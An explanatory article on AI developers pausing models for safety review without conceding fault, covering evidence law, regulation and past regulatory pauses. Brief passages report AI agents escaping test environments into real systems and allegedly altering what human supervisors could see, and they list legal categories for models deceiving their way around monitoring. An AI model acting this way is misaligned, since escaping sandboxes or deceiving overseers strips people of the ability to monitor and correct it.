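# Pausing an AI model for a safety review without conceding that it is unsafe

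## What a pause for safety review is

A pause for safety review is a temporary stop to the release, use, training or testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model while someone examines a question about its safety. The model's developer usually decides to pause, though sometimes a government or court orders it. Developers often add a non-admission, a statement that by pausing they do not concede any defect, breach of law or danger. A legal rule can have the same effect without a statement.

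AI models are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text, code or images. In pretraining, the first stage and the one that takes the most computation, the model learns from very large amounts of data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for doing them well. Frontier models are the most capable of their time, and many of them now work as agents, which run code, browse the web and operate other software as well as answering questions. Developers add safeguards such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that score as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* defines alignment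 as the process of making a system behave in accordance with human values and intent.

### What a pause is easily confused with

A permanent withdrawal differs from a pause in that the developer does not intend to bring the model back, though the difference is not always clear at first. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures a developer can take against a model already in use. Under shutdown, it groups removal from the market, cutting the power, decommissioning (which can include destroying the model) and a bar on redeployment until an independent review approves it. Of these, only destroying the model is necessarily final. Removal from the market is a pause if the developer states or implies conditions for a return, and it becomes a withdrawal if nobody ever meets them.

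A safety pause ends when someone has answered a question about safety, whereas an ordinary product delay ends when the product works or the chips arrive. If a company has both kinds of reason to wait, the label depends on which one it chooses to give.

In a rollback, the developer replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one, so users still have a service. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that treats rolling back a model and discontinuing it as alternative responses to misuse. The newer version may be paused while the older one runs. A rollback helps only if the older version lacks the fault, so O'Brien and colleagues also allow for pulling previous versions.

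In a compelled suspension, a government or court orders the stop. In June 2026, for example, a US government order took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. A company that obeys an order has not revealed its own view of the model, and it may openly dispute the reasons for the order. A government request falls between a compelled and a voluntary pause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that OpenAI delayed a model in June 2026 at the government's request, under voluntary agreements.

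A moratorium usually means a halt across the whole field. A developer can oppose one and still hold back a single model without contradicting itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay that announced a delay at his company (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Amodei (2026)). Rivals keep working during such a delay, which accounts for much of the disadvantage of pausing.

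### What a developer can stop, and what it costs

The most visible step in a pause is stopping public access, both to the app and to the interface through which other companies build on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a full shutdown can break customers' applications and send them to competitors, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. The damage grows with the age of the service, as more people come to depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model after three days, before many others depended on either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that shutdowns also disrupt the stable access scientists need to reproduce results. Once the weights are public, the developer can pause little, because others can run the model on their own machines.

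Stopping one feature is less disruptive than pausing the whole model. The developer might switch off web browsing, prevent customers from retraining the model for their own purposes, or cap the number of prompts per hour. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company reimposes such a cap on everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, and lifts it some months later.

A release hold temporarily keeps a finished or nearly finished model from the public. Customers lose nothing they already had, but the developer earns nothing from a model it has paid to train. Restricting internal use is a separate step. The developer may already be using the unreleased model to write code and run experiments, so restricting it slows work on the next model. The slowdown is hard to measure, but one indication comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers estimated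 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they credited much of the gain to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A developer can pause training during pretraining or RL. A halt to RL leaves a working model that is less capable than intended, and it leaves expensive computers idle unless the developer has other work for them. Halting pretraining, or starting it late, delays everything that follows. Existing products continue as before, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so customers may notice nothing for months. But the developer loses ground to competitors. Amodei argues, as ABC News reported, that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is a substantial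 part of such a lead.

Finally, a developer can stop testing. Tests of an agent's hacking skill can go wrong. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies got out of their test environments and, in some cases, into real systems. Stopping such tests removes this danger, but for a while the developer also loses the evidence it needs to judge whether the model is safe.

These stages are natural points for a pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led effort, recommends re-estimating catastrophic risk at each major checkpoint, including pretraining, post-training and internal deployment. Pausing at a checkpoint is less disruptive than stopping partway through a training run or interrupting a public service.

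### Six terms for describing a pause

Suppose a company runs a chatbot, Marlow, with two million users. On a Monday, a user reports that she asked Marlow for a scene in a stage play and got working instructions for a poisonous gas. On Tuesday evening, the company takes Marlow offline. It posts a two-sentence notice saying that it is pausing the service "while we look into a report about some answers" and that it knows of no harm to anyone. Two weeks later, the company brings Marlow back with a new safety classifier in front of it.

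1. *Scope* is what stops and what carries on. The app and the paid interface stop. The company's staff still use Marlow, and the training of its successor continues.
2. The *trigger* is the event, finding, request or order that leads to the pause. Here it is the user's message.
3. The *stated reason* is what the company gives out, in this case "a report about some answers". It is vaguer than the trigger, and it could also be misleading, if for example the message was the tenth of its kind.
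4. The *exit condition* is what must be true before the pause ends. Inside the company, the condition is that the stage-play trick may succeed no more than once in 1,000 attempts. In public the company has promised only to look into the matter.
5. *Who decides* that the condition holds? At Marlow's developer the head of safety signs, and the chief executive can overrule her.
6. *Disclosure* covers what comes out and when. The public learns of the pause at once, of the classifier after two weeks and of the test results after two months. It never learns how many people had used the trick before.

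Scope is the easiest of the six to get wrong. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks Anthropic announced in November 2026 as a delay to a model's public release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* said they applied to pretraining and treated a hold on new releases as a separate measure. Perez points out that even if an agent's model stops producing output completely, instructions it has already issued may still take effect.

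The conditions for ending a pause are the terms most often missing. Perez surveyed forty legal, technical and corporate instruments for governing AI and found that seven had binding stop requirements and none fully specified when operation may resume. Developers' own policies can be equally vague about what starts a pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without saying precisely what would make it necessary. O'Brien and colleagues give a better model in a second invented case, in which a company removes a chatbot after attackers defeat its filters. The company trains new defences, tests them, perhaps has outsiders certify the result, and only then restores the service.

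Who decides matters most when the condition is vague. If Marlow's developer had promised to return "when we are satisfied", the promise would depend entirely on who "we" were. One remedy is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's. The evaluator can check whether the developer has met its condition, but access alone doesn't give the evaluator the power to keep the model offline. Disclosure can also come very late. Perez records that Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training in February 2026 and froze some RL work in April, but didn't tell the public about either until August.

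### Four kinds of wording

Developers explain their pauses in a small number of ways, and the differences between them are larger than they sound.

A *denial* rejects a possible cause of the pause, for example by saying that it is "not because of any incident". Anthropic issued one in November 2026, when it delayed a model and said that no incident had caused the delay. Whether a denial is true doesn't establish whether the model is safe, because the denial is only about what triggered the pause.

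In a *reservation*, the company puts off judgement by saying it has stopped "while we look into it". It commits itself to an inquiry but not to any particular result. Marlow's developer did this, as did Amodei when he wrote, in a passage Johnson quotes, of limiting a model's internal use "while we continued testing".

*Uncertainty* goes further because it is based on evidence that already exists. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that a model in development had the highest level of hacking capability in its safety policy. Perez also records this phrase. The model had been tested, and the results were too strong to exclude that level. OpenAI was still describing what the model might be able to do, and did not claim that it had done harm or would.

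In a *concession*, the developer names a standard and says that something fell short of it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He was measuring the classifiers against the company's own requirement for future models, so he did not concede that the existing models are dangerous. Still, a company that misses its own standard cannot easily maintain that nothing was wrong.

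One announcement can contain several of these, each about a different thing, as the November essay did. Classifying individual sentences is therefore safer than classifying whole announcements.

### "Not shown to be safe" and "shown to be unsafe"

A developer can pause a model because its safety has not been shown, without having found it unsafe. Marlow's developer, for example, wants the stage-play trick to work no more than once in 1,000 attempts. With the new classifier in place, testers try 300 versions of the trick and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 in 100, ten times the limit, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore makes rates well above 1% unlikely but does not rule out lower ones. To support the claim of 1 in 1,000 equally well, the testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300, they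 have not seen the trick work with the classifier in place, but they have not shown that Marlow meets the company's standard.

Now suppose that ten of the 300 attempts had worked. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000 such a result would practically never occur, and the testers would have shown Marlow to be unsafe by the same standard. A review takes place between these two positions, and its purpose is to gather enough evidence to leave the middle. (Real attackers make things harder than the sums suggest. They do not try prompts at random, and they share the ones that work.)

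When the evidence shows a model to be neither safe nor unsafe, whether the developer should pause it depends on where the developer places the burden of proof. On the same evidence, Marlow would keep running under the rule "run unless shown unsafe" and be paused under the rule "stop unless shown safe". A developer that follows the stricter rule can therefore pause a model and consistently deny having found it unsafe. This is the strongest argument for taking such denials at face value, and it seems sound to me as far as it goes.

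A pause does make one modest concession, however, which is that the model's fitness for release is an open question again. Marlow was already public, so its developer had once judged it fit for release, and the pause means that the company no longer relies on that judgement. Whether Marlow is "unsafe" also depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* takes from a 1983 US National Research Council report the distinction between assessing a risk, which means describing how large it is, and managing it, which involves value judgements about what is worth accepting. Two people can agree that the trick works once in 500 attempts and disagree about whether Marlow is unsafe. If the developer denies that Marlow is unsafe without giving the success rate, readers learn that it considers the risk acceptable but learn little about how large the risk is.

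### Who is listening

A pause announcement has four audiences who want different things from it: regulators and courts, customers and investors, outside critics, and the developer's own staff. Regulators and courts want to know whether there was a breach or a defect, when the company learned of it, and whether the remedy works. They care more about what triggered the pause, and when, than about the announcement's tone. Customers and investors both want a date for the model's return. Customers also ask what they can use in the meantime, and for a hospital or a power company, a fallback is more urgent than an explanation. Investors ask what the delay will cost and whether there will be another.

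Outside critics look at what would end the pause and who decides whether that condition has been met, since a pause that the company can end whenever it likes may be little more than publicity. The developer's own staff often already know what triggered the pause. They want to know whether a warning from one of them can stop a model, and what will happen to their work. Rojas reported that during Anthropic's delay, the company moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects that included alignment. Admitting that the model is unsafe may satisfy critics and staff, but the admission may later be used in a lawsuit. If the company instead calms investors with a flat denial, a hospital's managers still don't know when the service will return.

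## What a pause admits in law

US courts treat a company's act of pausing a model differently from the notice that explains the pause. If the pause follows an injury, a rule of evidence usually prevents a claimant from using the pause itself to prove that the company was at fault. The company's words have much less protection, and a claimant may generally quote them against it, including sentences that its lawyers wrote to avoid admitting anything.

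### Rule 407 and the date of the injury

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 covers "subsequent remedial measures", steps taken after an injury that would have made that injury less likely. As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the rule bars a claimant from using such a step to prove that the defendant was negligent or otherwise at fault, that a product or its design was defective, or that users should have received a warning or instructions. If a shop puts down non-slip mats after a customer falls, the customer can't present the mats to a jury as proof that the shop was careless. Taking a chatbot offline after it has contributed to an injury also fits the rule's definition of a remedial measure.

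The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first, in a note that Crushendo's *FRE 407* quotes, is that making repairs after an injury "is not in fact an admission", since a careful owner might do the same after an accident that was nobody's fault. The second, which the committee found more impressive, is that people should not hesitate to make things safer for fear of creating evidence against themselves. The first reason closely resembles the argument that a developer can pause a model without having found it unsafe.

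The rule excludes the evidence only for certain purposes. A court may admit it for others, such as impeachment (attacking a witness's credibility) or, if the defendant disputes the point, proving ownership, control or the feasibility of precautions. If an engineer testifies that no filter could have caught a dangerous prompt, but the company installed one two weeks after the incident, the claimant can bring up the filter. Judges tend to read the impeachment exception narrowly, because otherwise any defendant who denied negligence would lose the rule's protection.

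The main difficulty for AI developers is that, since 1997, federal Rule 407 has applied only to measures taken after the injury. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, which explains a state rule modelled on the federal one, confirms that earlier measures fall outside it. A developer that pauses a model or holds its release because of a worrying test, before the model has harmed anyone, therefore gets no protection from Rule 407 if the model later goes into use and harms someone. This seems perverse, since a company that waits for an injury gets more protection, but the disadvantage is smaller in practice than it looks. A judge can still exclude evidence of the pause under Rule 403 if its unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, and a precautionary pause may well help the developer by showing that it took care.

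Two appeals court decisions leave further gaps in the protection for remedial measures. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), the Tenth Circuit held that a test done after an accident is not a remedial measure, although changes made because of the test are. By that reasoning, a court would exclude the pause from evidence but may admit the safety review's findings, unless they are privileged. In *O'Dell v. Hercules* (1990), the Eighth Circuit recognised an exception for measures ordered by a government authority, because excluding them does little to encourage voluntary repairs. A compelled pause could therefore get less protection than a voluntary one, even though it reveals less about the developer's view of its model.

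States have their own versions of the rule. *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* adds a paragraph that makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible to prove the defect. If a developer emails its Texan customers about "a defect in our filter", they can use the email as evidence, and the first half of the rule would not exclude it.

### Two claimants against one developer

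Marlow, the invented chatbot from the previous section, went offline on a Tuesday, a day after a user reported the stage-play trick. Suppose a man had used the same trick the Saturday before to make the poisonous gas, which injured his neighbour, Ana. Marlow came back two weeks after the shutdown with a new classifier. A month after that, somebody found a version of the trick that the classifier missed, and the resulting gas injured Ben. Ana and Ben both sue the developer in federal court.

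Ana can't use the pause or the classifier to prove that Marlow was defective or its developer careless. She could mention the classifier if the developer claimed that none was feasible, but the developer can prevent this by conceding that one was. The hearsay rule doesn't bar the notice, with its phrase "while we look into a report about some answers", because Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. A judge might still treat the notice as part of the pause and exclude it. Even if the judge admits it, it proves only that the developer knew of the trick by Tuesday, three days after Ana's injury.

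The complaint log would help Ana more. If Monday's message was the tenth of its kind, the first nine may show that the developer knew of the danger before Saturday, and Rule 407 doesn't cover them because a complaint isn't a remedial measure. The developer also said in the notice that it knew of no harm to anyone. If an earlier complaint mentioned a hospital visit, Ana's lawyer can use that statement to attack the credibility of the executive who approved it, if she testifies. The closest thing to a real admission might be an internal message in which the head of safety wrote on the Wednesday, "We should have had this classifier in March." An employee's statement about her own work counts as the company's statement for this purpose, though the developer would argue that Rule 407 excludes the message as part of the remedial measure.

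The developer can't make equal use of its own denial, because the notice would be hearsay if the developer offered it to prove that Marlow had harmed nobody. But if Ana quotes the notice selectively, the developer can respond under Rule 106. As amended in 2023, the rule lets a party require the rest of a statement when fairness calls for it, even over a hearsay objection. A non-admission is therefore mostly useful for adding context to sentences the other side has already quoted.

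Ben is in a much stronger position because the pause came before his injury, so Rule 407 does not protect the developer against him. He can show the jury the complaint, the pause and the developer's exit condition of at most one success in 1,000 attempts, and point out that 300 tests could not establish a rate that low. The developer would present the same documents as evidence of care, and a jury might agree. But once a developer has written down an exit condition, a later claimant can hold the developer to it. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague exit conditions, and may help explain the gap that Perez found.

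### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida is already using a developer's words against it. On 1 June 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land (2026) counted ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Prosecutors had earlier reviewed chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The case spent part of the summer in federal court while the state tried to have it returned to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In mid-September a federal judge sent it back to the state court in Highlands County (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit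 back to state court*).

On Friday 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. The following Monday Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI until trial. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and to stop marketing it as safe, reliable or accurate. The order would also require OpenAI to warn users of the risks each time they log in. Uthmeier argues that Florida's consumer law requires him to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, without separate proof of irreparable harm.

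The motion relies heavily on statements from OpenAI and its leaders, including the company's disclosures about agents that broke into outside systems, a warning from its newest board member, Paul Christiano, and Altman's remarks to the UN Security Council. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the line "Defendants admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works" and traces it to comments by Altman and other technology leaders that AI was advancing so fast that countries needed to cooperate on safety. The state therefore used "admit" to describe a general remark about the field. In a passage quoted in Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), the state's lawyers also wrote that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the injunction. That overstates their position, because a chief executive can favour an industry-wide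 slowdown and still oppose an order that binds only his company.

OpenAI cited the pause in its defence. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Florida Phoenix, whose report WLRN carried, that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* carried the same reply. A pause weakens the case for urgency, since a court has less reason to forbid what a company has already stopped. But OpenAI alone decides when this pause ends. In federal court, under *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a defendant who stops voluntarily can have a case dismissed as moot only if it is clear that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. The Florida judge is applying state law to a different question, whether to grant a temporary order, but Uthmeier can similarly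 argue that OpenAI might resume. His first demand would in effect make the end of the pause depend on an outsider's approval instead of OpenAI's confidence.

The Evidence Code, a lawyer's guide to the rules, explains that section 90.407, Florida's counterpart to Rule 407, also bars using later repairs to prove negligence or culpable conduct. The section would probably do little to help OpenAI here. The training pause followed incidents with agents, whereas much of the suit concerns how ChatGPT affected its users, and the state can rely on the disclosures without mentioning the pause. In ruling on an injunction, the judge also has to decide what OpenAI may do next, and may want to know why it paused training.

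No ruling on the motion had emerged by late October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the injunction only as something Uthmeier had requested. In separate federal suits over the same shooting, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", as Field (2026) puts it in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The families and survivors amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. If judges accept that ChatGPT is not a product, a pause can no longer be evidence of a product defect, though negligence claims could survive.

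### Stopping a sale without a finding of hazard

Product regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. A company that suspects a fault in a heater or a cot must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) early, often before it knows whether the fault is real. Few companies would do so willingly if each report counted as an admission, so under federal regulations (16 CFR § 1115.12) a firm "need not admit, or may specifically deny" that its information supports the conclusion that a product is defective or dangerous. A firm that denies this must still report as soon as it has information from which it could reasonably conclude that a reportable defect or risk exists, and it breaches that duty if it waits for certainty.

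The CPSC's Fast Track programme extends the idea from reports to recalls. The commission introduced it in August 1995, according to its *Recall Handbook*. To take part, a firm must immediately stop selling and distributing the product and be ready to offer consumers a refund, repair or replacement. *How to Conduct a Recall* gives the firm 20 working days to begin the recall. In return, CPSC staff do not make a preliminary determination that the product contains a defect that creates a substantial hazard. On the standard track, they eventually decide whether the product is defective. If a firm refuses to stop selling, its case moves to that slower track and the staff examine the hazard, according to National Law Review.

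Fast Track lets a firm pause without conceding that its product is unsafe, but the firm must deal with the units already in people's homes and involve officials in planning the remedy. An AI developer that posts a notice saying it has paused "out of caution" takes on neither duty. An injured customer can still sue without an official finding, though the CPSC suggests that a quick recall may reduce the number of lawsuits. It is doubtful that Fast Track could ever apply to a chatbot, because the statute covers consumer "articles" and the status of software delivered online is unsettled. Legislators could use it as a pattern for AI models, but developers cannot rely on it now.

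### The European Commission's power to request a withdrawal

The European Union has powers written for AI models. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, and under Article 93 it may, "where necessary and appropriate", request three kinds of action from a provider:

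- measures to comply with the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, or withdrawing or recalling it.

None of these requests requires the Commission to find that the provider was at fault. The first implies that the provider is falling short of its duties, but the second depends only on concern about a risk, and the third need only be necessary and appropriate. If the provider fails to comply with a request, the Commission may fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose that fine, the Commission must find fault, meaning that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

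A provider may be able to avoid a formal request, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first open a "structured dialogue". If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". The formula comes from EU competition law, where, according to the preamble to the 2003 regulation, such a decision leaves open whether there was ever an infringement. The AI Act has no matching explanation, but the natural reading is that the Commission likewise closes the matter without deciding who was right. X made a somewhat similar bargain in 2024, when it gave an undertaking to an Irish court.

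Such a decision ends only the Commission's own case. Private claimants can still sue, and there EU law takes almost the opposite approach to Rule 407. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product was defective must take into account any recall or other safety intervention, whether by an authority or by the company. The preamble adds that an intervention should not by itself create a presumption of defectiveness. A court in Berlin or Paris could therefore consider a pause that an American jury might never hear about, though the judge would be free to give it little weight.

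### Incident reports in California and New York

A pause may have a trigger that the developer must report to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

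- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

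New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not apply to the pauses of 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul described its reporting deadline as 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident occurred, which is much shorter than California's.

Under both laws, whether a developer must report depends on what the model did, not on whether the developer paused it. Ana's serious injury would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, because nobody stole Marlow's weights or lost control of it, and the harm fell far below the catastrophic threshold. Marlow's developer could therefore take the service offline for months without filing a report. By contrast, Florida's motion alleges, according to WPTV, that OpenAI agents worked out how to change what their human supervisors could see. If the agents did this, and if it showed enough added risk, California's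 fourth category could apply whether or not OpenAI paused anything.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't easily compare them with a company's public explanation. But that explanation is still subject to SB 53, which prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A developer that says "we have paused while we investigate" runs little risk under this provision. If it says the model poses no catastrophic danger, it needs reasonable grounds for believing so.

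## 2023 to early 2026: services paused while regulators inquired

Regulators could not enforce laws written for frontier models until 2026. In earlier pauses they relied mostly on data protection law, especially the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or the company's legitimate interest, and it must tell people what it does with their data. Regulators were therefore usually asking whether the company had broken privacy law, and an admission of fault would have been strong evidence that it had.

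### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had a data breach. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI later told the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, that press reports of the breach had prompted the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists broader reasons, including the use of personal data to train ChatGPT's algorithms, inaccurate information about people, and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13.

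OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy. Altman wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, but maintained that it complied with privacy law, according to The Decoder (2023). OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked the authority to lift the order.

The Garante replied on 11 April with nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out in full. By 30 April OpenAI had to meet seven of them:

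- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training;
- let people object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from third parties;
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- show the notice to users in Italy before they signed up or when they next logged in;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
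- give users an easy way to object to such training, if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18.

Under the other two conditions, OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until 31 May to submit a plan for proper age verification.

An outsider could check most of the first seven items by opening the website. The list came close to the full exit condition that Perez could not find in any of forty instruments. The Garante alone judged whether OpenAI had done enough, but it did not ask the company to admit breaking the law. In the press release *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2023), the authority said it would lift the order because the matter would no longer be urgent, and that it would continue its inquiry into possible infringements.

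ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. "We have met or clarified the issues raised by the Watchdog," a spokesman said, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). If that wording is exact, OpenAI could treat some of the issues as misunderstandings by saying it had "clarified" them. OpenAI did make real changes, though, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that it applied them across Europe.

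The inquiry lasted much longer than the pause. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had failed to notify the authority of the breach, and had not carried out the information campaign. The campaign was due after ChatGPT's return, when the Garante could no longer use the block to enforce it.

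On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision because the Garante had lost its authority over the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator in that country. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, so the judge held that the Garante should have passed the case to Dublin. She did not examine OpenAI's other arguments, including those about its legal basis for training, so the only court to hear the case did not decide whether OpenAI had complied, as Altman had claimed three years earlier. The blog article *Establish, Then Escape?* disputes her reasoning on jurisdiction. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, calls the Garante's findings "difficult to contest on the merits" and notes that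 no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

### Meta and X in Ireland

Meta and X both have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead supervisor. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram across the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA). The DPC raised concerns, and the privacy group Noyb objected publicly. On 14 June Meta paused the plan, which according to Silicon Republic was due to take effect on 26 June. No user lost a service, though Meta complained that Europeans would wait longer for the benefits of AI.

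The regulator and the company gave different accounts of who had decided on the pause. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause". Meta said it was "disappointed by the request" and remained "highly confident that our approach complies with European laws and regulations", as quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention*. Each account suited the party that gave it, since Meta could stop without seeming to share the DPC's doubts and the DPC got a pause without having to defend an order in court.

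Neither statement included a condition for ending the pause. The DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an opinion on training AI with personal data, and the board adopted one in December 2024. Meanwhile, Meta gave people clearer notices and better ways to object, removed identifying details from the data, and added filters to the model's output. Training resumed in May 2025, about eleven months after the pause, on terms that a Cross-Border Data Forum author thought "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal. The DPC also asked Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). A company can improve a plan that already complies with the law, but changes this large make Meta's high confidence look partly like a negotiating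 position.

The DPC dealt with X more forcefully. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court over X's use of public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers in an AI case before. On 8 August X gave the court an undertaking, a formal promise that a judge can enforce. X agreed to suspend its processing of the EU and EEA users' posts it had used to train Grok between 7 May and 1 August (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024), but the chatbot stayed online.

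X made the undertaking permanent on 4 September, 27 days later, and the court struck out the case. X promised to delete the posts and not to process them again. This was a substantial concession in practice but not an admission, since the case ended before a judge had decided whether X broke the law. The DPC stated as fact that X had processed the data, whereas The Journal, an Irish news site, wrote that X was "alleged" to have done so. Deleting the posts also does not remove what a model may already have learned from them. The reported terms concerned the data, and the settlement left open what would happen to a model trained on it.

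### DeepSeek in South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission soon became concerned about how the app handled data, including transfers to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it made improvements, and DeepSeek agreed. The app was removed from South Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February.

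In a press release quoted by Fortune (2025), the commission reported that DeepSeek had "acknowledged that considerations for domestic privacy laws were somewhat lacking". The wording is the commission's and the concession is mild, but it goes further than anything OpenAI or Meta said while regulators were examining their services.

The pause was narrow. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the chatbot on the web. The commission explained that a full ban "could be controversial before its liability is officially determined", according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*. Companies make much the same argument for themselves, that a precaution should not be treated as a finding of fault. Because the pause was so limited, users whose data was already at risk got little more than advice to be careful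 about what they typed in.

On 24 April, the commission concluded that at its launch DeepSeek had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, according to Reuters' *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent* (2025). Downloads resumed later that month, about ten weeks after they stopped. In Italy, OpenAI's service had returned a year and a half before the regulator ruled on its past conduct. South Korea's regulator ruled before DeepSeek returned, but the ruling did not prevent the return because the regulator considered separately whether DeepSeek had broken the law in January and whether it could now comply.

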